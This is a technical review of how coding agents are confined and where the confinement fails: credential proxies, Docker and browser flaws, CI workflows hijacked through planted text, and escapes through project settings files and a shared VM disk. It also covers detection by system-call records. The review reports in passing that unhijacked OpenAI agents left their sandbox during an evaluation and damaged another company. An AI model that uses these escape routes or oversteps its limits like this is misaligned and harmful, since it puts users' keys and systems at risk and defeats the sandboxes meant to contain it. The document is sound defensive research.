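In Joshi's self-assessment, Crewroom broke Joshi's own rule for the fixed places in at least one run. Joshi published the verdict without the details, presumably because the flaw hadn't been fixed. According to the catalogue, such a rule commonly fails when a harness runs commands in a sandbox but runs its own file tools outside it, as Claude Code does, because those tools can then read the hidden files. Joshi alone designed the checklist, built Crewroom and scored the result, so the passes deserve more doubt than this failure.

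### Lists, empty folders and cleared variables

The simplest protection is a list of forbidden names. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system for running coding agents that uses one on macOS. Programs can read most of the disk, but the sandbox blocks paths that match patterns for SSH keys, cloud logins, package tokens and the system's password store. The list misses any secret with a name nobody thought of, such as a backup copy that ends in ".bak". Joshi adds that the sandbox must stop programs from renaming a forbidden file or any folder above it, because a program could otherwise give the file an unlisted path and read it.

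On Linux, Aegis OS hides password and key files by putting an empty folder in place of every user's home folder in the sandbox, then attaching only the agent's workspace, the compilers and the downloaded libraries. A program in the sandbox can't read a key stored in a home folder, whatever the file is called, because the file isn't there. But tools may then miss settings they need. For example, hiding Git's global configuration can make every Git command fail. An administrator also has to list any secrets stored outside the home folders. The agent can still read a project's .env file, because it works in a copy of the project that leaves out only large folders such as build output and version history.

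Zhao tried to read ten credential files from inside the sandbox, and all ten attempts failed on both macOS and Linux. One file was in a folder called custom_vault, meant to represent a location that no list would contain. But the macOS list contains that name, so only the Linux result supports the claim that Aegis OS protects unknown locations. Zhao also reports that an earlier Linux test passed because a configuration mistake had hidden the whole workspace.

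Zhao repeated the ten reads in an imitation of the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes, with the folders .ssh, .aws and .gnupg blocked. Four reads succeeded, all of login files directly in the home folder. Blocking the three folders explains only three of the six failures, so the imitation must have blocked more than Zhao describes. Blocking even those three folders is more than Claude Code does by default.

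Neither method affects environment variables. Joshi's approach removes variables with secret-looking names from every command's environment, along with the agent's own credential. Like any forbidden list, this can miss secrets, since a variable called DATABASE_URL may well contain a password. Aegis OS clears the whole environment instead, so a command that needs a token fails unless the harness supplies the token another way.

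Keeping a secret out of files and variables doesn't protect it if the agent can read it from memory. Daytona, which provides sandboxes for agents, passed the user's credential to a process inside the sandbox, and its standard setup let any program there become administrator without a password. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), anyone with a shell in the sandbox could therefore read the credential from memory and impersonate the account. Daytona fixed this on 9 April 2026, the day a researcher reported it.

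A proxy keeps the credential outside the agent's sandbox. It receives the agent's web requests and adds the credential only to those that the user's rules allow.

| Method | Login files in the home folder | The project's .env file | Environment variables | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden names | Hides the listed ones | Can hide it, but may break the project | No effect | Secrets under unlisted names |
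| Leaving files out of view | Hides all of them | No effect, unless the harness leaves it out too | No effect | Secrets elsewhere on the disk; tools without their settings |
| Removing variables | No effect | No effect | Removes some or all | Commands that need a token fail |
| Proxy outside the sandbox | Replaces keys for web services | Can replace keys for web services | Can replace tokens for web services | The agent can misuse approved requests |

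The proxy works only for credentials sent in web requests. A program that signs files with a private key or logs in directly to a database still needs the secret itself or another kind of go-between.

### How a proxy adds the credential

Suppose an agent has to file a bug report in a GitHub repository that belongs to a company called Acme. In Aegis OS the request goes like this:

1. Before the session, the user gives the proxy the real GitHub token, with a rule that allows it only for reading and posting under Acme's repositories.
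2. Aegis OS starts the agent's command with an empty environment and a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands for the token.
3. The command prepares a request to GitHub with the placeholder where the token belongs. It sends this to the proxy, because the operating system blocks every other route to the network.
4. The proxy identifies the agent by the connection the request came in on and ignores any identity claimed in the request.
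5. It resolves ".." and encoded characters in the web address, and then compares the domain, the action and the path with the user's rule.
6. It searches the address and up to 64 kilobytes of the message for known secrets and common key formats.
7. If everything passes, it replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request to GitHub. Otherwise it returns an error and keeps the token.

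Step 5 repeats the path check from the file system, because an address that seems to be under Acme's repositories may lead elsewhere on GitHub.

Encryption complicates step 7. A program normally encrypts its request so that only GitHub can read it, which prevents the proxy from finding the placeholder. The proxy therefore has to decrypt the traffic, and programs in the sandbox have to trust a certificate the proxy issues for the session. Zhao notes that some existing command-line tools need this extra setup.

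The proxy lets the agent use the token without learning it. A hijacked agent could still post Acme's source code in a bug report, because the rule allows posting there and the search in step 6 looks for keys, so it would miss ordinary code. It would also miss a key that the agent had encoded. But because an attacker can't get the token itself, they can't use it from another machine or after the session.

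Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, handles SSH keys in a similar way. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese report on an August 2026 post by Docker, explains that code in the virtual machine can't read the user's key but can ask a helper program on the host to log in with it. Docker's network rules allow SSH connections only to addresses and ports that the user has listed.

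### A vault passes sixteen tests

Corvic AI, which employs Kenney and colleagues, sells a system called Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code chooses a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the matching credential to requests for that connector's web host. Kenney and colleagues wrote down the expected results of 16 probes in seven areas, then ran the probes in two experiments on the system on 27 September 2026. All 16 gave the expected result.

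In one experiment, code in the sandbox called GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub responded as if the user had logged in. The code could not find the credential in its 20 environment variables, its own prepared request or 12 common storage places. The researchers also called three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. A request to OpenAI failed because it had no login, so the vault had not attached the GitHub token to that request. Two internal addresses where cloud machines can obtain temporary logins did not respond.

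The successful GitHub call matters most for interpreting the other results, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. The other experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, which refused the request because the vault had put the key in a header instead of the web address. The mistake exposed nothing, but GitHub is therefore the only service for which the credential both worked and stayed hidden.

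Sixteen probes of a company's own product on one day can show that the design worked in those cases, but not how often it would fail. Kenney and colleagues did not test how the vault stores its keys, or what happens when a website redirects a request elsewhere or an attacker controls an approved website. The probes were scripts, so the experiments also didn't test what a hijacked agent might do with the access it had.

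On a scale up to 25, the researchers judged that the vault reduces the threat of a user pasting a key into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the threat of connectors with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The smaller reduction reflects a gap in what the vault checks. If it checks only the web host, it will add a GitHub token to any request to that host, including a request to delete a repository when the token permits deletion. Aegis OS's rules on actions and paths address this weakness, and Kenney and colleagues recommend similar checks outside the model.

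### Docker's proxy and the changed destination

A proxy protects a key only if it checks the key's destination every time. In late 2026 Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that Docker Sandboxes did not always check. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, arose with third-party agent kits, which are packages that set up an agent and its connections.

When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which web domains could receive the developer's key. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not the domain. If an update to the kit changed the destination to an attacker's server, the proxy added the real key and sent it there without asking the developer. The virtual machine remained intact, and the agent never held the key. The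 mistake resembles a check-to-use race that stays open for weeks, like the one Commey fixed in approvals to read a file.

The flaw affected 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google, from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The new version enforces approved destinations separately for API keys and for OAuth credentials (tokens a service issues after a user logs in), and treats an approval with no destination as missing. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and the technology magazine PCQuest reports that widespread exploitation has not been confirmed.

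Users of the affected versions can't easily check whether an attacker took their keys. Docker's log recorded the connections it allowed but not whether it had added a key to them, so a theft would have looked like normal traffic. Anyone who updated a third-party kit during that period has good reason to replace the keys the kit used as well as install the new version.

### Browsers that read local files

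Some assistants include a web browser so the agent can preview a page it is building. An ordinary browser stops a page from reading files on the user's disk. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that the company Forever Security found that this kind of protection failed in five assistants.

| Product | What an attacker's page could do | Response and status on 29 October 2026 |
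|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read files across the disk | No reply to a report of 27 July; no fix |
| VS Code | Read files across the disk | Microsoft declined the report; no fix |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk | Anthropic declined the report but accepted another company's a day later; not listed among the unfixed products |
| Cursor | Run a program, after the user approved a command | Fixed on 1 October |
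| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address above a fake login form | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |

For the first three products, the user had to open a rigged project and click a link to a page stored in it. Claude Desktop and VS Code limited such pages to the project folder, but not the background scripts that a page can start. Codex had no folder limit for these pages. In Forever Security's test, the page collected SSH keys, .env files and npm tokens and sent them out.

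Anthropic and Microsoft rejected the reports because the user had agreed to trust the project folder. Anthropic had given the same reason for rejecting Wiz's report on links. Gal Weizman of Forever Security replied that everyone agrees to trust the folder because assistants are unusable otherwise. The vendors again have a point, since a trusted folder can also contain malicious build scripts, but that point is much weaker when a developer has confined the agent's commands and doesn't expect a preview window to be less restricted. As with Crewroom, one tool that ignores the limit is enough to expose the files.

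### Workflows that published their own secrets

Many software projects use agents in automated workflows that read each proposed change, run commands and post a reply. These workflows often have tokens for calling a model and writing to the repository. In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security reported attacks on workflows in the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The workflows used configurations that the vendors shipped or recommended. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets.

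The attack text was in the description of a proposed change, which anyone could submit. The harness approved a command because it only read data, and then published the command's output because the workflow normally posts its results. Either step could be harmless alone, but together they put a secret on a public page, where the attacker could read it. By the last round, Meged was recovering secrets without any connection to an attacker's server.

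Anthropic paid Meged for the findings and patched the vulnerabilities. Meged says each patch closed the specific hole. Google issued an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10 because its Gemini CLI had failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. In OpenAI's case, one stage of a workflow could leave files that the next stage trusted.

Meged proposes checking again wherever another part of the system uses the agent's output. A command that is safe when only the developer sees the result may be unsafe when the workflow publishes that result. A simpler precaution is to split the workflow so that the stage that reads strangers' text has no secrets and a separate stage posts the reply.

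Owners have very little time to react once a secret is public. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted working keys in 300 decoy software packages called Docker images and recorded who used them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that, in the first round of 100 images, bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and 93% within five minutes. Bots may watch other kinds of public page less closely, but an owner who finds the leak the next morning is probably too late.

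The study also gives some support for narrow permissions. In the second round, nobody ran up charges on the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions, while other keys lost their whole balance. The unrestricted keys sometimes sat idle for weeks before being used, possibly while thieves resold them, so a key that shows no activity may still be compromised.

### Limiting where a secret can go

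If an agent does read a secret, blocking its network access can still stop the secret from leaving the machine. In Zhao's imitation of an ordinary sandbox, the same 4 of 10 attempts to read credentials succeeded whether the network was on or off. All 20 attempts to send secrets out or misuse them online succeeded with the network on, and none did with it off. However, turning the network off also stops the agent from installing libraries or using web services. Joshi leaves open whether the network should be off by default, but points out that when it is on, hiding secrets is the only defence against the agent sending them out.

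Most systems compromise by allowing a list of addresses, which then has to apply to every route by which data can leave. Docker Sandboxes limited web traffic but not DNS, the service that looks up the numerical address for a name such as example.com. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that the sandbox's DNS server forwarded any name for lookup without checking the list. A program could send out data as part of a name, and whoever ran that domain would receive it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 as affected.

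An approved address can also lead to the wrong account, because many customers share large services such as GitHub and a list of approved domains doesn't separate the user's account from a stranger's. According to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published flaws, Docker disclosed in October 2026 that its proxy could forward a sandboxed program's own credential alongside the one the proxy had added. If the service accepted the program's credential, a hijacked agent might be able to upload data to an attacker's account.

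### What system-call records add

Because these limits can fail, some organisations also check records for signs of theft. The transcript shows the model's tool calls and their results, but a tool may also do things that don't appear there. A tampered tool could read a credentials file, send it over the network and still return the correct answer. A record of system calls would show that the tool opened the file and made a network connection.

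King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected transcripts and system-call records from 4,047 sessions, some normal and some with attacks. Each session ran a coding agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a new container. The attacks included tampered tools, instructions planted in files and web pages, and malicious user requests. The researchers then tested ten detectors on the transcripts and tool descriptions, on the system calls, and on both together.

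System calls alone could distinguish attacks from normal work, but combining them with the application's records generally worked better than using either alone. Each was poor at detecting some attacks that the other revealed. For instance, a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's description is visible in the application's records but may not cause any unusual system call. The system calls in the median malicious session resembled those in the median normal one, and differences appeared only in the most extreme tenth of the measurements.

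The study leaves out agents built into code editors and desktop applications, where many developers use them. It also assumes that the agent doesn't tamper with the recording. Records made inside a sandbox would probably have missed the Docker flaw, because the proxy added the key outside the sandbox and they would have shown only a connection to the proxy. Catching that flaw requires the proxy to log which credential it added and where it sent it.

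King and colleagues designed their detectors to examine a session after it has ended. If the session published a key, bots may already be using it by then.

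## How do hijacked agents cause effects outside a folder they cannot leave?

A hijacked agent that can write only inside its folder can still leave files there for other programs to act on. Besides source code, a project folder usually contains settings that specify which copy of Python to use, which tasks the editor should start and which programs Git should run after certain events. The editor, its extensions and Git read these settings and start the programs they name outside the sandbox, with the ambient authority of the developer's account.

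Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven flaws in four coding agents. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that an unconfined program would later run, load or treat as safe, so it didn't have to break its sandbox. The three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors agents on developers' machines.

### From planted text to the host

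Suppose a developer keeps a project in /work/app, confines the agent to that folder with a sound sandbox, and asks it to find out why a test fails.

1. The agent reads the documentation of a library that the project uses, in which someone has planted instructions.
2. The agent follows them and writes a settings file in /work/app that names a program to run when the project opens. The operating system allows this because the file is inside the root.
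3. The agent repairs the test and finishes. The sandbox has had nothing to refuse.
4. The next morning, the developer opens the project. The editor reads the settings file and starts the program under the developer's account.
5. The program reads the developer's login keys, which the agent could not have opened itself.

The editor is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Better path checks would not have helped, because the agent used only a file it was allowed to write.

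The agent's reachable set is therefore larger than the sandbox's rules suggest. Let D be everything the agent can reach directly. Let h₁, …, hₙ be the programs outside the sandbox that obey a file the agent can write or a request it can send, and let A(h) be everything that program h can reach. The hijacked agent can then reach

D ∪ A(h₁) ∪ … ∪ A(hₙ).

A sandbox makes D small. But on an ordinary laptop, nearly all the other programs run under the developer's account, so each A(h) is roughly everything that account can open. One such program gives an attacker about as much access as thirty would, so removing some of them makes the attacker's search harder but doesn't reduce what a successful attack gains. To limit the gain, the designer has to keep the agent from reaching any of these programs or restrict what the programs can reach.

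### Seven findings in four products

Cohen and colleagues published their findings on 20 July 2026 and traced them to four causes. The last row of the table follows the more detailed account in *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) because the vendors gave three different answers.

| Product | What a hijacked agent could use | Cause | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox's rules had left open | Allow-by-default rules | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
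| Antigravity | An editor task that the host later ran | Project configuration that acts as code | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0; CVE-2026-48124 |
| Cursor | The project's own copy of Python | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder that the rules did not recognise | Project configuration that acts as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
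| Codex CLI | A Git command on the list of safe commands | Commands approved by name | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Privileged local services | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and the Gemini CLI team did not treat it as a vulnerability |

Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that Cymulate had described a similar technique earlier in the year. Pillar's contribution was to find the technique in products from three vendors.

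### Rules that allow by default

Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, used the Seatbelt sandbox to confine the agent's commands on a Mac. The sandbox profile allowed every operation except those on a list. Pillar found that the list omitted operating-system features an agent could use to run code outside the sandbox.

Such a profile fails for the same reason as a list of forbidden files, but it has even more to cover. Whoever writes it must think of every local service, every way to attach a disk or start a program, and combinations of these. A hijacked agent can also try one feature after another until something works.

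Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because an attacker would need social engineering, or a developer who trusted a repository containing planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports, citing Neowin, that Google did not patch either flaw.

Lisichkin's fix is to reverse the profile so that it forbids everything except what the agent needs. Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI already worked this way, and Lisichkin found that this blocked the route that had worked in Antigravity. The main work is finding out what the agent needs, because a missing entry breaks a legitimate tool.

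### Settings that start programs

Four of the seven findings involved project files that cause a program to run. The best documented is CVE-2026-48124. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124*, Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run hooks from the project file .claude/settings.local.json without asking for separate approval. The hooks ran with the user's permissions when the agent finished its turn, so an attacker didn't have to wait for the developer to reopen the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), the entry in a Spanish government catalogue, rates the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10 and lists access to local data and persistence across turns among the possible consequences.

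The file holds settings for Claude Code, and Cursor presumably read it so that projects prepared for Claude Code would also work in Cursor. Claude Code's own sandbox made the file read-only. Whether a file is dangerous therefore depends on every program that reads it, and the developers of one harness can't know what every other editor on the machine will do with a project file.

Another finding involved a project's Python virtual environment, which an agent has good reasons to change, such as installing a library. Cursor's Python extension looked for such environments and ran their copy of Python outside the sandbox, even if the agent had replaced that copy with another program. A list of protected settings files would not have included the Python program.

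Even a well-known set of files, such as Git's, is hard to protect. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which a hijacked agent in Cursor could write Git's settings, including hooks that Git runs automatically. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5, in February. But Pillar found that Cursor's path-based rules failed to recognise Git's data folder when it had a name other than .git. Cursor's Git extension read the settings in that folder and started a helper program named in them. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

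### A settings file that did not exist yet

Claude Code had a flaw with the same consequence and a simpler cause. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725*, the Linux sandbox made the project's .claude folder writable and one settings file in it read-only, but did not protect the main settings file, settings.json, if it was missing when Claude Code started.

If a project had no settings.json, as many don't, malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and put hooks in it. The next time the developer started Claude Code, it ran those hooks outside the sandbox, with the developer's permissions. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

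GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10, according to NVD's record. That is a high rating even after accounting for the attack's need for certain conditions in the target and some ordinary action by the user, such as restarting the program.

The record doesn't describe the repair, but Claude Code now closes this gap by putting an empty placeholder at the path of a missing settings file. Making the whole folder read-only, as Codex does with .git, would also protect any settings file that a later version adds.

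These products repeatedly mishandle missing files. This caused one of the two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server and the faulty link check that Cato reported in *DuneSlide*. In each case, the developers had protected existing files but had not thought through what the code would do when a file did not exist.

### Commands approved by name

Codex CLI has a list of commands it treats as safe to run without approval. One was git show, which normally displays a past change. Certain arguments make Git do more, such as write a file or start another program, but Codex approved the command by name without checking for them. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid Pillar a bounty for a high-severity bug.

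Cohen and colleagues recommend that a harness judge the exact command, including its arguments, the folder it runs in, the settings that apply and its possible side effects. That would be hard for a filter to do well, since Zhong and colleagues found even long rule lists unreliable.

An earlier flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, shows that checking a command's arguments can also fail. Cursor implicitly trusted the shell's built-in commands, so the agent could use them to change environment variables without approval. A hijacked agent could change the variable that sets which program Git uses to display long output. When the developer later approved an ordinary Git command for listing branches, Git would start the attacker's program.

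In its account of the flaw, Docker points out that the approval prompt was accurate and the command in it was harmless. Reading the prompt carefully would not have helped the developer, because it did not mention the earlier change. In the *GhostApproval* cases, by contrast, the prompt named the wrong file.

@IT reports that the attack worked even when the list of approved commands was empty. Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in January 2026 by requiring approval for any command that its parser can't classify. Cursor's documentation now describes the list as a best-effort measure that attackers can bypass. Pillar wants the industry to abandon such lists and give agents full shell access only inside an isolated environment.

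A harness that keeps its list of commands could run them in a sandbox that forbids all writing and all network access, with a fresh set of environment variables. A command that really only reads files in the project would still work. If a command's arguments made it write a file, the operating system would block the write, whatever the command was called. The command could still put a secret into the transcript, so the sandbox would have to limit reading as well.

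### Services that act for the agent

Programs send requests to Docker's background service through a socket, a connection point that appears in the file system. Lisichkin found that agents in Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach this socket on a Mac when the user had enabled network access. Docker's service could then give the agent read and write access to the user's whole home folder. The deny-by-default rules in all three sandboxes worked, but they covered only the agent's own processes, and it was Docker that opened the files.

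Lisichkin sent the same finding to all three vendors. Cursor agreed it was a flaw, rated its severity high and fixed it. Debian's *CVE-2026-73218*, a public record that closely matches Lisichkin's description, lists 3.0.0 as the fixed version.

OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but marked it as informational and declined to request a CVE number. It said Codex's current permission system blocks such sockets unless the user's settings explicitly allow one, so this was not an escape from the default sandbox. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk.

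Lisichkin's account supports a fix for this flaw only in Cursor, although Techzine reports that the vendors have resolved it and Pillar's summary lists it as fixed. Codex users appear to be safe if their version has the separate rule for sockets. Gemini CLI users have to block access to Docker themselves or keep the network off, which also blocks the Docker socket because macOS treats connecting to it as a network operation.

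OpenAI's argument is partly reasonable, since no sandbox can protect a user who deliberately connects it to Docker. But a developer who turns on network access so the agent can download a library has not knowingly given it control of every container on the machine. The two permissions need separate switches, which OpenAI says Codex now has. A warning in the documentation protects only people who read it and understand that "network access" includes access to a service on their own computer.

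A permitted service on another machine can open the same kind of route. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that had not been hijacked reached the internet during an evaluation in July 2026, through flaws in a package service they were allowed to contact.

### Claude Cowork and the shared disk

A virtual machine should make most of these routes harder to use because the agent's programs run under a separate kernel, though this depends on what the host shares with the machine. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI reported a flaw it named SharedRoot in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for working with a user's files.

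The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that Cowork on a Mac ran the agent in a Linux virtual machine. Each session had a seccomp filter and its own temporary account without special rights, and the user chose which folders to connect. However, Cowork also gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire disk, in a location that only the virtual machine's administrator account could see. The folder limit therefore depended on the agent never becoming administrator inside the virtual machine.

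The researchers used a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The agent could then read and change whatever the logged-in user could on the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, and no permission prompt appeared. It did not have to attack the hypervisor, because Cowork had already shared the Mac's disk with the virtual machine.

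Unlike the agents in most of Pillar's cases, this agent had to break something. The demonstration also began with a short message from the researchers, so it shows that the agent could carry out the escape, but not how often planted text would get it to try.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running the agent in the cloud by default, but people who choose to run it locally remain exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users ran local sessions. The new default did not repair those sessions, so some coverage is misleading when it says that these users were affected until a patch arrived. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* dates the disclosure to 23 July and likewise says that local users have to harden their own configuration.

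Accomplish AI recommended attaching only the folders that the user connected. It also recommended making it harder to become administrator in the virtual machine by tightening the seccomp filter, stopping the kernel from loading extra modules automatically, and preventing ordinary accounts from creating namespaces. The demonstration had used a namespace to reach a part of the kernel normally reserved for administrators.

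Sharing fewer folders with the virtual machine is the better fix. Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argues that kernel flaws of this type appear regularly in Linux, and that a virtual machine may run an old kernel for some time after a patch is available. If the host shares only the connected folders, an agent that takes over the virtual machine will find none of the Mac's other files there. As a fallback, Accomplish AI also suggested sharing the whole disk read-only, which would stop the agent from altering files but not from copying the keys.

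### Does trusting a folder make its contents the user's responsibility?

Many code editors ask the developer to confirm that a folder is trustworthy before they run anything in it. Google cited this step to argue that the attacks on Antigravity were difficult, because the developer first has to trust a poisoned repository. Anthropic went further and rejected Wiz's report on links, and later Forever Security's report on the built-in browser, because in its view the product isn't meant to prevent such attacks once the user has trusted the folder.

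The vendors' best argument is still that if a developer trusts a stranger's project and builds it on the host, a poisoned editor task can do nothing the build script couldn't already do.

Pillar responds, according to The Next Web, that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk of using coding agents. Developers open unfamiliar projects all the time, so an attack that depends on their doing so is not difficult in practice.

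A better objection is that the developer decides whether to trust the folder only once, before the agent starts work. That decision is a judgment about the workspace's author, and it can't account for files that don't exist yet. The agent may write the harmful settings file weeks later, after reading a web page or a comment by somebody who has never contributed to the project, even if the developer wrote every other file in the folder. NVD's description of the Cursor hook flaw lists a malicious workspace and a file created by the agent as separate sources of the hooks.

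A developer accepts the trust prompt to let the project's programs run, and separately turns on a sandbox to limit what the agent can do through them. If trusting the folder made the developer responsible for everything the agent later wrote there, the sandbox would stop accidental writes elsewhere but do little against a hijacked agent.

The vendors' position is therefore strong for harmful files that arrived with the project, provided the developer also runs the project's code unconfined. It is weak for files that their own agent created. A product could distinguish the two by recording who wrote each file and asking for approval again when the agent has changed something that can start a program. Cohen and colleagues recommend both measures.

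The disagreement also affects severity ratings. Cursor's hook flaw and Antigravity's editor task work in nearly the same way, and both need planted text to reach the agent. Cursor's flaw has a public record with a score of 8.5, while Google downgraded Antigravity's as hard to exploit. Cursor acknowledged and fixed more of what researchers reported, which partly explains why it would look less safe in a comparison of published vulnerabilities.

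### What researchers have shown and what attackers have done

The published accounts of Pillar's findings, CVE-2026-25725 and the Cowork flaw describe researchers' tests or possible attacks, and none names a victim. Some of the tests also left out the hijacking. In his demonstrations, Lisichkin gave the agent explicit instructions because those are the easiest to reproduce, and he says the same instructions would also work in a README or code comment. That is plausible, given how often the unprotected agents in the CapScope experiment followed planted instructions. But an attacker's success rate would depend on the model and the wording of the instructions, and Lisichkin did not measure it.

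The public databases add little evidence about exploitation. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) includes an assessment that lists exploitation as "none", but the assessment is dated 6 February 2026, the day the record appeared, so it can't cover anything later. For the Git flaw that Cursor fixed in February, CVELogic shows an exploitation score of 0.48%. This score comes from EPSS, a statistical model, and is a forecast of how likely attackers are to use the flaw in the near future rather than a count of attacks.

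A victim would not easily notice such an attack either. When an editor runs a poisoned task, the records show the developer's editor starting a program under the developer's account, as it does many times a day. Cohen and colleagues say this step is invisible by default on a developer's machine because it happens within one user session and crosses no network. They sell a product that watches for it, but their reasoning does not depend on the product. A lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

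Two real incidents resemble this pattern but don't match it. The s1ngularity malware used coding agents, but it was already running on its victims' machines and had no sandbox to escape. In the OpenAI evaluation, agents left their sandbox and damaged another company, but no attacker was directing them.

Researchers have exploited these flaws in shipping products, so a developer can reasonably treat them as real risks and install the fixed versions. There is no basis yet for estimating how often anyone has used them against real people.

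### Closing the routes

The available defences either keep the agent from influencing programs outside the sandbox or limit what those programs can do.

| Defence | What it would have stopped | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Make configuration files read-only | Hooks, editor tasks and Git settings at known paths | Files that nobody listed, such as a replaced copy of Python |
| Run helper programs under the agent's limits | Harm outside the folder from anything the agent wrote for those helpers | Helpers that need wider access, and damage inside the folder |
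| Block local services | The route through Docker | Work that needs the service |
| Judge commands by their effects | Safe-looking commands that write files or start programs | Reads that put secrets into the transcript |
| Give the agent a private copy of the project | Poisoned files taking effect before the developer accepts them | Harmful changes that the developer accepts |

Protecting configuration files is the easiest of these measures, and NVIDIA already lists it as mandatory. It interrupts some ordinary work, because developers ask agents to set up build tasks and test runners. Requiring approval for those changes is reasonable if the prompt includes a warning that the file can start programs outside the sandbox. The protection fails when the list of protected files and folders is incomplete. Cursor's developers protected Git's settings but missed a folder with another name, and Claude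 Code's developers protected one settings file but missed another that did not exist yet in the same folder.

Running the helpers under the agent's limits avoids that weakness. If Cursor's Python extension had run the project's copy of Python inside the sandbox, a replaced copy could have done only what the agent could already do, even if nobody had predicted that this file mattered. This approach suits an extension that identifies a version of Python, since it needs to read the project and little else. It is harder to apply to a Git extension that uploads the developer's work, because a proxy or similar go-between would have to supply the login.

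The safe default for local services is to block every socket and let the user permit individual ones by name. A developer whose tests need containers can run the agent in a virtual machine with its own container service, so the agent controls only the containers inside that machine. Lisichkin also recommends human review of sensitive actions and stronger isolation, such as gVisor, which handles programs' system calls itself instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel.

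A private copy of the project delays all these effects until the developer accepts the agent's work. @IT's report compares Docker Sandboxes with and without such a copy. By default, the agent works on the developer's live project folder. Programs on the host can then use a poisoned Git hook or build file in that folder, and the hook doesn't appear in Git's list of changes. An optional setting gives the agent its own copy. If the developer then brings the work back through Git, hooks aren't transferred, and changes to build files show up for review.

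The private copy works only if it is complete. Docker Sandboxes can also share a store of agent skills (reusable prompt files) between sandboxes, and every supported agent can change it unless the user turns this off. A hijacked agent can alter a skill, and the next agent that loads it reads the attacker's text. The altered skill doesn't run on the host by itself, so the risk is confined to the sandboxes, but the skill remains after the first sandbox is destroyed.

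## Can authority be limited to one task and then withdrawn?

A root the user sets at the start stays the same for the whole session. The agent may need a file for only one step, such as a neighbouring module it must edit before the tests pass, but it can keep opening that file until the session ends. If it reads a planted instruction an hour later, the attacker can use that file too.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), named for this leftover access, describes PORTICO, a monitor between the model and its tools. PORTICO grants access to particular files for one step and withdraws it when the step ends. Landlock can only take access away from a running process, so temporarily widening access requires a program that decides on each request separately, such as Commey's broker.

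### From request to closure

PORTICO uses a task contract written before the agent starts. The contract lists the files and commands the agent can use from the beginning, the extra ones it may request, the events that end each grant, and what stays forbidden throughout. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to pass an optional timeout setting from src/api.py to src/serialization.py.

| Step | What the agent does | What PORTICO does |
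|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the task | Offers the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test |
| 2 | Tries to read notes/packaging.md | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
| 3 | Requests access to src/serialization.py | Finds a matching rule in the contract and grants access |
| 4 | Reads and edits the file | Allows both |
| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | Withdraws the grant before the agent's next request |
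| 6 | Tries to use the file again | Refuses, because the grant has closed |

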